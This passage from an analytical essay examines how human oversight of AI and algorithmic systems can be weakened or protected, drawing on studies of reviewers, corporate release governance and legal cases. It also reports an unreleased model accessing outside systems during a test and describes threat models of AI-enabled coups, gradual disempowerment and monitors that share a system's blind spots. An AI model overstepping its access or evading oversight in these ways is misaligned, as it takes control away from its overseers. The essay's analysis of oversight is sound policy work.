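One of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues address is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and asks the user to authorise each step of a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but they share Green's worry about misplaced trust in explanations, and a tired reviewer would still have to read them.

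The last objection is that well-aligned systems, which reliably do what people want, won't need much oversight. The paper answers that nobody has demonstrated such alignment yet, and that training on users' preferences can't produce it if users prefer agreeable answers that make them less vigilant. This is a good reply to anyone who would drop oversight today, but a weaker one to someone who expects an automated check to do the overseeing.

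Their case is plausible, but it relies heavily on research into other kinds of automation and on programmers' self-reports. Anthropic's testers grew less careful within a session, which is good evidence of fatigue. But a night's sleep may cure fatigue, while a lost skill takes much longer to recover. He and colleagues measured how much work reviewers did, but not whether they got worse at it.

If Mitchell and colleagues are right, overseers become more replaceable without anyone intending it. A reviewer who has lost her skill catches fewer errors, so her employer loses less by replacing her with a classifier. The programmer who approved everything because she was tired never feared for her job, but she may eventually be at risk of losing it.

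### Who can hold back a model?

The companies that build these agents also decide when a new model is safe enough to release. They make such decisions far less often than a programmer clicks "approve", but each one can matter a great deal to the company's revenue and to everyone else.

At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, so the group has no veto. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, leadership also appointed the group's members for one-year terms and could renew them, so a member who kept recommending delay would have depended on those same leaders to keep her position.

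The board committee has more power. It can delay a launch over safety concerns (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*, 2024). Its members are directors, so an executive who dislikes their decision can't simply reassign them.

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members had no financial stake in the company. The officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, was a co-founder. That probably made him much harder to push out than an ordinary risk manager, but it also gave him a large stake in the company's success.

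Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors and can elect a majority of the board, which protects them from the chief executive. They have less protection from investors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has revised its scaling policy since 2025, so the division of work between the officer and the chief executive may have changed.

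### OpenAI's new reviews and halt system

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its rules, called the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

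OpenAI evidently can hold back a model it has paid to build, but the company itself decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. An overseer's veto matters when the leadership wants to go ahead with a release, and this decision doesn't show who would have won such a dispute.

In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its controls during research, use by its own staff, and public release. A model now needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. The review before staff use fills a gap. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues had warned that companies appeared to have no governance for models they used only internally, even though their most advanced systems would be used there first.

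OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online anyway. People can also order a halt, and the system then cuts off a research job's output within 35 seconds, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Unlike the automatic stop, the manual one depends on an engineer being willing to interrupt an expensive job. It also amounts to a veto only if the manager who wants the job finished can't restart it soon afterward.

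OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its models and safeguards on site. The arrangement has procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, which should make it harder to pressure an assessor. However, OpenAI chose the assessors, much as factories in Gujarat once chose their auditors, and being able to publish a damaging finding is different from being able to stop a release.

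### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had already tried to use its formal power against the company's management. On paper, the directors were about as hard to replace as overseers can be, because they ran the nonprofit that controlled the business and chose their own successors, and investors had no vote.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and from the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them but gave few details. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered both men jobs and was ready to hire anyone who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to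 remove Altman.

OpenAI announced Altman's return within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board, and two new directors joined the one who stayed.

Nobody had the legal right to dismiss those directors, but the staff could get around the board's authority by threatening to move to Microsoft, which would have left the board in charge of a nearly empty company. The board had authority over OpenAI but could not stop the people and money that made it valuable from going elsewhere.

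Several things may explain why so many employees took Altman's side. Some had a lot of money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Loyalty probably mattered too. The directors also handled the decision badly. They hadn't prepared the staff or Microsoft for it, and employees had little reason to accept a drastic step that nobody would explain. With a fuller explanation, the board might have kept more support, though perhaps not enough to survive.

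Accounts also differ on how far the conflict concerned safety. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the removal. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, said Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be partly right, since a board can't judge safety if it can't trust the information it receives. But the directors were trying to remove an executive, not to stop the release of a particular model, so their defeat is only indirect evidence about safety vetoes.

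Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. He also sat on the Safety and Security Committee when OpenAI created it that May, and left when it became an independent oversight committee in September. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that the committee would remain part of the nonprofit and could halt a release. Weakening the committee now risks a dispute with both states, a protection the 2023 board lacked. But nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the change. Employees could also threaten to walk out, as they did in 2023, if the committee blocked a model that most of them wanted to release.

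### The people who left in 2026

Safety staff can threaten to leave too, but a few resignations put less pressure on a company than 700 would. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

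These resignations are evidence of serious disagreement about risk, but they don't prove that either company overrode a veto. Someone may leave because managers ignored her objection to a particular model, or because she thinks nobody should be building such models. Writing a safety report also doesn't give its author the right to block a release.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to resign. A well-known researcher who resigns publicly can embarrass a company and make it more careful with those who remain. But if the most cautious employees follow Bengio's advice, the companies' internal reviews could become more lenient even if no one is fired.

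## Is a human veto worth keeping if an automated check is more accurate?

Patients and borrowers lose nothing when an operator replaces a human reviewer with software that makes better decisions. The argument for replacing the reviewer is that review exists to reduce errors and the software makes fewer of them. If both premises are right, an operator that keeps the reviewer accepts extra wrongful denials and bad loans for the comfort of having a person involved.

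A more accurate check doesn't by itself justify removing the human veto, because the operator could use the check and still let the reviewer overrule it. The veto is worth keeping if her overrides remove more errors than they add. In studies of recruiters and judges, economists found that most overrides made outcomes worse.

### Recruiters who overruled a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that were filling simple service jobs, like data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but recruiters could still hire whomever they preferred. A recruiter made an "exception" by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one went unhired.

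Across 445 recruiters and about 91,000 hires, when a recruiter's rate of exceptions to the hiring test was one standard deviation higher, the people she hired left 6–7% sooner. If recruiters made exceptions because they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have found better workers. Early departures are expensive in this job, where half of workers leave within about 99 days and the first few weeks are paid training. The exceptions also didn't bring in noticeably more productive workers, although only some of the firms had data on output.

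The study's main weakness is that nobody recorded job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. But the result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this was less likely. Green applicants whom recruiters first passed over for red ones and later hired also stayed about 14% longer than those red applicants.

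Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could limit recruiters' discretion or try "finding new managers who are less biased." The second suggestion amounts to replacing overseers because they override too much. They also warn that their findings may not apply to skilled jobs, where a manager's own impressions may be more useful.

### Judges who overruled a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and then one of 62 judges decided. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. They overrode 18% of all recommendations and 54% of recommendations to detain.

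A judge who releases more people will see more of them misbehave, even if she judges well. The economists therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 of every 100 defendants, the algorithm released the 80 it scored as safest. Nobody could observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the economists could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

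The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The remaining 10%, about six judges, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, but they made better use of facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

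If the city had replaced all 62 judges with the algorithm, it would have had less misconduct, but it would have lost six judges who improved on the algorithm. The city could not have identified those six by counting how often each judge overrode the algorithm.

### People checking newer AI systems

Those algorithms were simple scoring tools, and newer systems leave people less to correct. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI system by itself, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Their earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found that combining the two improved results when the human alone was better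 than the AI system, and worsened them when the AI system was better.

These averages cover many kinds of teamwork, not just vetoes, and the results varied widely between experiments. An operator also has to choose between the human and the AI before seeing any results, when it is harder to tell which is better.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a human reviewer may be able to improve on a model's accuracy. On questions that ranged from science to spotting deception, the model GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of human raters 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so knowing exactly when to listen to the people would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The researchers' best simple method, which relied on how confident each side was, reached 69.3%. But the raters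 were members of the public recruited online, and an expert in one field might have corrected the model more often.

People may also be reluctant to accept a harsh verdict. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people statements that might be lies, along with verdicts from a supposed AI lie detector. People departed from the verdicts more when these were given with higher confidence, especially when the verdict was that somebody was lying. Their changes never improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Although the detector was fictitious, the participants probably were reluctant to accuse somebody of lying.

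### The argument over doctors

The case for removing the human has gone furthest in medicine. In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and three others. It argues that in tasks such as diagnosis, AI alone will probably give better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI. They write that having a doctor correct the AI system's errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance."

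Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 doctors who reviewed most of the same cases. The essay attributes the poor results of teams of doctors and AI to distrust of algorithms, which is strongest among experts, and to doctors losing skills as they rely on AI. It acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the subject, since Vinod Khosla invests in OpenAI and Neal Khosla runs an AI health company.

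John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that doctors have to be in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. His point is about what patients want, which may change once they see the error rates. Ranji argues more convincingly in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing well on a measurable task doesn't always help patients. In a trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI assistant improved how clinicians recorded diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often. But the same standard applies to doctors' vetoes, and there is little evidence that they make patients healthier either.

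Smaller studies suggest when a doctor adds something to an AI system. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, accuracy rose from 75% with the usual resources to 82–85% with AI. The AI system alone scored 90%, although its lead over the clinicians using AI could have been due to chance. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI system's predictions, because they gave those predictions too little weight. They did improve when they had information about the patient that the AI system lacked, an advantage the six good judges also had.

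### Where reviewers did help

Courts in Los Angeles handle up to 30,000 requests a year to rule against people who haven't responded to a debt lawsuit, and court attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, looked at 92 of these requests that the court had approved and found six with defects that should have prevented approval.

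They then built an AI assistant that checks each legal requirement and cites the exact passage behind its advice. In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6% more accurate and 26% faster than those without it. They also did better than the assistant alone on six of seven requirements, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and they caught most of its mistakes. The students had up to ten minutes per case and citations they could verify quickly, and many reviewers of AI output have neither.

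The experiment also shows why a reviewer who is often wrong may be worth having. Let a be the share of her refusals that are right, H the harm each of those prevents, and C the cost of a wrong refusal. Her refusals are worth making if

a × H > (1 − a) × C.

The date of the last payment helps decide whether a debt is too old to sue over. When students without the assistant rejected a case because of that date, they were right 41% of the time. Those rejections are still worthwhile if an unjust judgment does at least one and a half times as much harm as a wrongly rejected claim. With the assistant, students were right 57% of the time, so their rejections are worthwhile if an unjust judgment does at least three-quarters as much harm as a wrongly rejected claim.

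An operator could get more refusals from an automated check by making it stricter, so a human veto is worth keeping only if the human catches different mistakes than the check does.

### Removing a bad overseer

Even people who want to keep human vetoes should want some way to remove an overseer. An overseer whom nobody can dismiss may stop reading the files, decide out of prejudice, or grow too close to the firms she oversees. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples after the Supreme Court ruled that they could marry. Voters had elected her, so no manager could fire her. Her deputies began issuing the licences only after a federal judge jailed her.

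It is hard to remove people for being wrong without also removing them for refusing. Suppose two clinicians each make 20 mistakes in 1,000 files. One blocks 20 correct denials, and the other signs 20 wrong ones. They are equally accurate, so if the company dismisses the first and keeps the second, it is punishing refusal, even if it gives the reason as "quality". A fair test would count both kinds of mistake, weigh them by the harm they do, and leave the scoring to somebody who doesn't profit from signed denials.

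The threat of removal doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior. Defendants' misconduct barely changed. Voters hear about defendants who commit crimes after release but rarely about those jailed needlessly. Elections don't test accuracy, so this doesn't show that removal for proven inaccuracy would fail.

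An algorithm's advice can also protect the person who follows it from blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares judges' bail decisions with and without a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40%, which fits the idea that the advice made leniency less risky for the judge. By the same logic, an overseer who wrongly overrides an algorithm bears the blame alone.

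### Rare disasters and shared blind spots

A check that is more accurate on average can still make rare catastrophic errors, which Meta's error figures also leave out. Suppose a check makes one such error in every 100,000 decisions. A trial on 10,000 past cases would have a 90% chance of containing none, so the operator could test the check honestly and still not discover the problem.

A person might not catch the catastrophe. Someone who has approved 99,999 harmless files is unlikely to be reading closely, and Anthropic's testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that its classifier missed. For foreseeable disasters, a fixed limit may work better than either, as Citigroup's hard blocks did. A person is most useful when the warning sign never reaches the software, for example if a patient mentions on the phone that she lives alone up three flights of stairs.

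A check can also share the blind spots of the system it is checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this by dividing the share of the system's own errors that the check misses by the share of independently planted errors that it misses. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of cases wrong and the check misses 10% of planted errors. If their failures were unrelated, 1% of all cases would be errors that got past the check. If the check misses 40% of the system's own errors, that figure rises to 4% and the ratio is 4. An operator that tested the check only on planted errors would not discover the 40% miss rate.

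Buying the check from another company may not help much, since AI companies train their models on much of the same public data. A regulator could run its own check, which would stop the operator from adjusting it, but the regulator's model could miss the same errors. A better remedy is a different kind of check, such as a mathematical proof, a fixed rule, or a person who forms an opinion before seeing the machine's answer.

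### Refusing an unlawful order

An automated check is accurate only relative to some standard, which the operator usually sets. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated many debts by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year, which was not a lawful basis for claiming the money. A check that verified the arithmetic perfectly would have approved all of those debts. Under that standard, a reviewer who rightly refused to send the notices would have been counted as making more errors than the check. The argument for replacing the reviewer therefore fails here at its first premise, that the check is more accurate.

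The best-known refusals of this kind came from people their boss could replace. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Robert Bork, the next in line, dismissed Cox that evening. Nixon only had to ask a third person, so neither refusal was a veto, but they helped cause a public outcry. Within two weeks Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor, and a court later ruled that the dismissal was illegal.

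Software could also refuse such an order, without risking a career, and could automatically notify a court. But if the president's staff controlled the software, they could change its rules in an afternoon without any public resignation. If a court controlled it, the refusal might be harder to override than Richardson's was. Independent control therefore matters more than whether a person or a machine refuses.

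Some parts of a human overseer's job are harder to automate. A person can recognise an abuse that nobody wrote a rule against, although language models can increasingly do this too. A person can also testify about who gave the order and what they said. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reserves three tasks for people even when automated checks work well: deciding what the standard should be, answering for the outcome, and halting the system when every internal check may be compromised.

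### When leaders need fewer people

Nixon needed Bork because a president can't run a justice department alone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to whole societies, arguing that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and workers spend it on things they want. Strikes and boycotts also have force because of this dependence on people.

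The argument is that firms and states would no longer depend on people if AI did the work. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that didn't. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies could use their wealth to shape its laws. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food even as the economy boomed. All of this could happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it.

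*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how people could deliberately remove the human veto to seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him, so that nobody is left to refuse his orders. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a takeover.

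| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Leaders have needed many people's cooperation | History |
| People have sometimes stopped leaders by refusing | Cases such as the Soviet commandos who would not storm the Russian parliament in 1991, or OpenAI's staff in 2023 |
| Software is replacing some overseers | Cases such as Meta's risk reviews |
| AI could replace most of the people whom institutions need | Forecast |
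| Institutions would then stop serving people | Argument, with disputed historical parallels |
| People could not regain their influence | Argument |

The closest parallel is probably states that live on oil money instead of taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that such states tend to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and found no sign that oil had made them less democratic.

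Critics of the gradual version answer that people could own shares in AI companies, or that governments could tax the profits and pass them on. Others expect people to ask trustworthy AI advisers whether they are losing power, and to act on the answer. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* replies that such answers tend to rely on one institution to rescue another when both need people less and less. Voters can rely on a government to tax AI companies only while they control it. This is a good reason not to assume that the rescue is automatic, but it doesn't show that the rescue would fail, because voters could still use their votes before their work loses its value.

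Davidson and colleagues' remedies for coups include building AI systems that refuse to help, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and buying them from several suppliers. An automated system could then restrain a leader much as a reluctant officer does. But soldiers differ, and a general planning a coup can't be sure how many will obey. Copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse, so he would only need to change the model or find someone who could.

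## How can a veto be protected and its strength measured?

An operator can say that its overseers have a veto, and the overseers can believe it, even if nobody has checked. Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to run "explicit tests of reviewing power" instead of relying on such assurances. They suggest measuring how long reviewers spend on each case, how many planted errors they catch, how often they override the system or pass a case upwards, and whether they could change outcomes. They don't test these measures in the paper. They also argue that reviewers need "organizational protection", but their indicators for human oversight don't cover what happens to a reviewer's job after she refuses.

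### Four tests

Planting known bad cases among the real ones shows whether a reviewer notices problems. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that it had made up a fake surgical gel and a plan to test it on people. It sent the plan to three ethics boards of the kind that must approve such research. Two rejected the plan and one approved it.

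Someone other than the operator should choose the planted faults, because the operator could pick ones that any reviewer would catch. The test should also include sound cases, since a reviewer who refuses everything catches every planted fault. It needs many cases, too. A reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 planted faults scores 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

An overseer may do well on planted cases and still have her real refusals overturned, so somebody has to track those too. The record should show whether each refusal stood and, if it didn't, who released the item and whom that person answers to. Suppose that 70 of her 100 refusals stand, an independent panel reverses 10, and her manager reverses 20. Her veto held in 80 cases, because a reversal by an independent panel doesn't count against it. Her manager's 20 reversals are more worrying if they involved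 the most valuable items, where an operator has the most to gain from overruling her.

Reviewers often don't know what became of their objections. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's chats with students. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, even after the researchers improved the interface. Their doubts were reasonable, since the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback first and the course team used it to update the assistant only once.

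A log of reversals misses any item that the operator sends to a second reviewer under a new case number. An auditor therefore has to match refused items with later submissions about the same patient, product or piece of code, including reworded ones. Items that never reached a reviewer leave no refusal to match. The auditor can estimate how many of those were bad by taking a random sample of everything that skipped review. If 50,000 outputs skipped review and 20 out of a sample of 1,000 were bad, then about 1,000 of the 50,000 were bad.

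The last of the four tests compares how long reviewers keep their posts after refusing. It is the only one that tests for punishment, and it is the easiest to misread.

### Do frequent refusers leave sooner?

Two hypothetical insurers each have 100 reviewers who often refuse to sign denials and 100 who rarely do. At both companies, 28 of the frequent refusers leave within a year, compared with 16 of the others. Both companies appear to punish refusal.

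Suppose an outside auditor has tested every reviewer on planted cases, some bad and some sound, and calls a reviewer accurate if she does well on both kinds.

| | Frequent refusers who left | Rare refusers who left |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, accurate | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Company A, inaccurate | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Company B, accurate | 14 of 50 (28%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
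| Company B, inaccurate | 14 of 50 (28%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |

When the auditor compares reviewers of equal accuracy, Company A is no more likely to lose those who refuse often. It loses its inaccurate reviewers, and more of them happen to be frequent refusers, perhaps because they block correct denials. Company B is more likely to lose frequent refusers, however accurate they are. A regulator that looked only at the totals would treat the two companies alike.

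The gap at Company B could still have an innocent cause. The frequent refusers may work in a city where other employers pay better, or they may get the hardest files and burn out. Assigning files at random would deal with the second explanation. The gap could also be due to chance, since even the overall gap of 28 to 16 would turn up about one time in 20 if refusing had no effect on who left. UnitedHealth has enough care coordinators for this test, but a clinic with six reviewers is too small.

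The test also fails when the threat frightens everyone out of refusing, because then nobody leaves for refusing. An auditor could catch this by asking reviewers for a confidential opinion on a sample of files they had already decided. If a reviewer privately calls 30 out of 200 denials wrong but signed 25 of those 30, that suggests she signed them out of fear rather than a lack of skill.

### Making an overseer harder to remove

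The most direct protection against the threat of dismissal is to let an operator remove an overseer only with an outside body's consent. This makes her harder to replace and gives the outside body a chance to ask what she has recently refused. The evidence for this protection is indirect. In the employer surveys, for example, workers who were hard to replace had more say over how they did their jobs. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive protects overseers from dismissal for doing their work, but it doesn't require an outside body to approve a dismissal beforehand, so an overseer may have to sue after losing her income.

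A body whose consent is needed to remove an overseer must be able to block the removal, not just receive notice of it. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct in US government departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law, but she didn't reinstate the inspectors who had sued. She reasoned that the president could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

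Requiring an outside body's consent to dismiss an overseer also keeps bad overseers in place longer. If the body takes six months to decide, an incompetent clinician reads files for another six months. An operator that can't get consent can also keep the overseer but stop sending her anything important. The rule should therefore also cover reassignment, a cut in her caseload and the end of a contract.

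Fixed terms also weaken the threat of replacement if the operator can neither shorten nor renew them. Auditing provides some evidence for this. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied Chinese audits, where the partner in charge must hand over a client after a set number of years. Auditors corrected the client's accounts more often in the departing partner's final year and in the new partner's first year. The final-year result is more relevant here because a partner who is about to lose the client anyway has less reason to please it. But she also knows that a successor will soon review her work, which could explain the same result.

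Rotation loses experience, though. A reviewer who needs a year to learn a system and leaves after three spends a third of her term learning. If a strict reviewer has two months left, an operator can also hold back a doubtful product until she has gone, or let her know that it will give her a well-paid job afterwards if she cooperates. Banning reviewers from taking such jobs for a year or two after they leave would help, but it would make the post harder to fill.

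### Who picks the reviewer, and how many times?

Having a third party assign and pay reviewers goes further than either of these, because it works against three mechanisms. The operator can't threaten a reviewer's income, hire only lenient people, or shop for the most lenient one available. It also has the best evidence of the protections here, from the Gujarat experiment, although the re-checks may account for part of that result.

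Weaker versions win support more easily. Anthropic showed members of the US Congress a draft AI safety bill that would let AI companies pay the evaluators who test their models, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition rules out a bonus for a good report, but a company could still hire a different evaluator the year after a bad one, which is how Gujarat's factories kept their auditors compliant under the old system.

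Central assignment costs money and time, and a randomly assigned reviewer may know little about the product. The operator can still decide what the reviewer sees. It can also lobby whoever makes the assignments, and it has only one body to lobby if assignment is centralized.

A ban on resubmitting a refused item unchanged blocks only opinion shopping. American medical research has a partial ban of this kind. A hospital's managers can't approve a study that its ethics board has rejected, but the researchers may be able to take it to a different board. In 2002 the US Food and Drug Administration considered requiring researchers to tell each new board about earlier reviews. It dropped the idea in 2006 because it concluded that board-shopping wasn't a big enough problem to need a rule. In the fake surgical gel case three years later, two boards rejected the study and a third approved it. A company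 that received the two rejections first could have taken the study to the third board and had it approved.

A ban on resubmitting refused work unchanged is easy to evade, because an operator can alter one sentence and an AI agent can produce a hundred variations in a minute. It would be safer to send every revised version back to the reviewer who refused the original, or at least to show the refusal to the next reviewer. Either rule makes wrongful refusals last longer, so the ban needs a route of appeal.

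If each item needs two independent approvals, an operator who finds one compliant reviewer still needs another. If each reviewer independently passes 20% of bad items, both will pass only 4%. If half of all bad items are too blatant for anyone to pass and each reviewer independently passes 40% of the rest, both will pass 8% of all bad items. But if each wrongly refuses 10% of good items, the pair will block 19% of them, and the operator pays for nearly twice as much reviewing.

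Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dangerous drug before one of them gives it to a patient. *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the research and found too little evidence to say that two checks led to fewer errors than one. One likely weakness is that the second nurse often knows what the first one concluded. Each may also rely on the other to be careful. A double check of an AI pipeline could fail in the same ways without any interference from the operator. The operator can also pick both reviewers, and then ask a third when one of them refuses.

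### Reasons, appeals and limits

Reversing a refusal quietly is easier than defending the reversal in writing. Operators should therefore log every override, with the reason for it and the name of the person who made it, whether a reviewer overrides the AI system or a manager overrides the reviewer. The log mainly helps prevent bypass, and most of the tests above can't be run without it.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend free-text fields in which people justify a decision in their own words. Requiring a written reason only for refusals could discourage them, so the operator should also require one for a random share of approvals. Reviewers might still paste in a stock phrase. A worse problem is that the operator could use these records to identify its strictest reviewers and decline to renew their contracts. An outside body could hold the reviewers' names and give managers only the reasons.

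Allowing appeals to an outside body protects the veto by making a compliant reviewer less valuable to the company. If the body will overturn a bad denial anyway, the company gains little from someone who signs it and has less reason to threaten or replace someone who won't. But if hardly anyone appeals, as the patients suing UnitedHealth allege, the company keeps nearly all it gains from bad denials. The overseer should also be able to appeal when a manager reverses her decision, because she knows about the case and the patient may not.

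Outside review is slow, and an operator can respond to a ruling by issuing a new denial, as naviHealth did. The obvious fix is to let a ruling stand until the operator shows the same outside body that something has materially changed.

Finally, someone other than the operator can control the automated limits. Citigroup's own staff could triple a price threshold without asking anyone outside the business. No bank can loosen the market-wide circuit breakers on US stock exchanges, which halt trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. Like a hard block, these circuit breakers don't depend on an employee being brave enough to intervene. They stopped the market four times in March 2020, when many firms would have had reasons to loosen their own limits.

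*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would create a similar power over AI models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. But an outsider usually knows less about the system than its builders, and may set a limit that is too tight or too loose and be slow to correct it. Operators can then avoid the limit by using another market, splitting up an order, or giving a new model an old model's name.

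### Laux's institutional distrust

Most of these protections are designed for cases where the overseer is honest and the operator is self-interested. Johann Laux, whose ideas the EDPS took up, distrusts the overseer too. In his 2023 article *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, he takes his model from democracies, which build distrust into their institutions. They hold elections, divide power and let courts review officials' decisions without first proving that any official is corrupt.

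Laux derives six principles from this tradition. Overseers should have to justify their decisions, serve limited terms, and decide together with others. No institution should have unlimited powers. People should be able to challenge decisions and hold someone accountable for them, and the process should be transparent. Several of the protections above, including fixed terms, two approvals, logged reasons and outside appeals, put these principles into practice.

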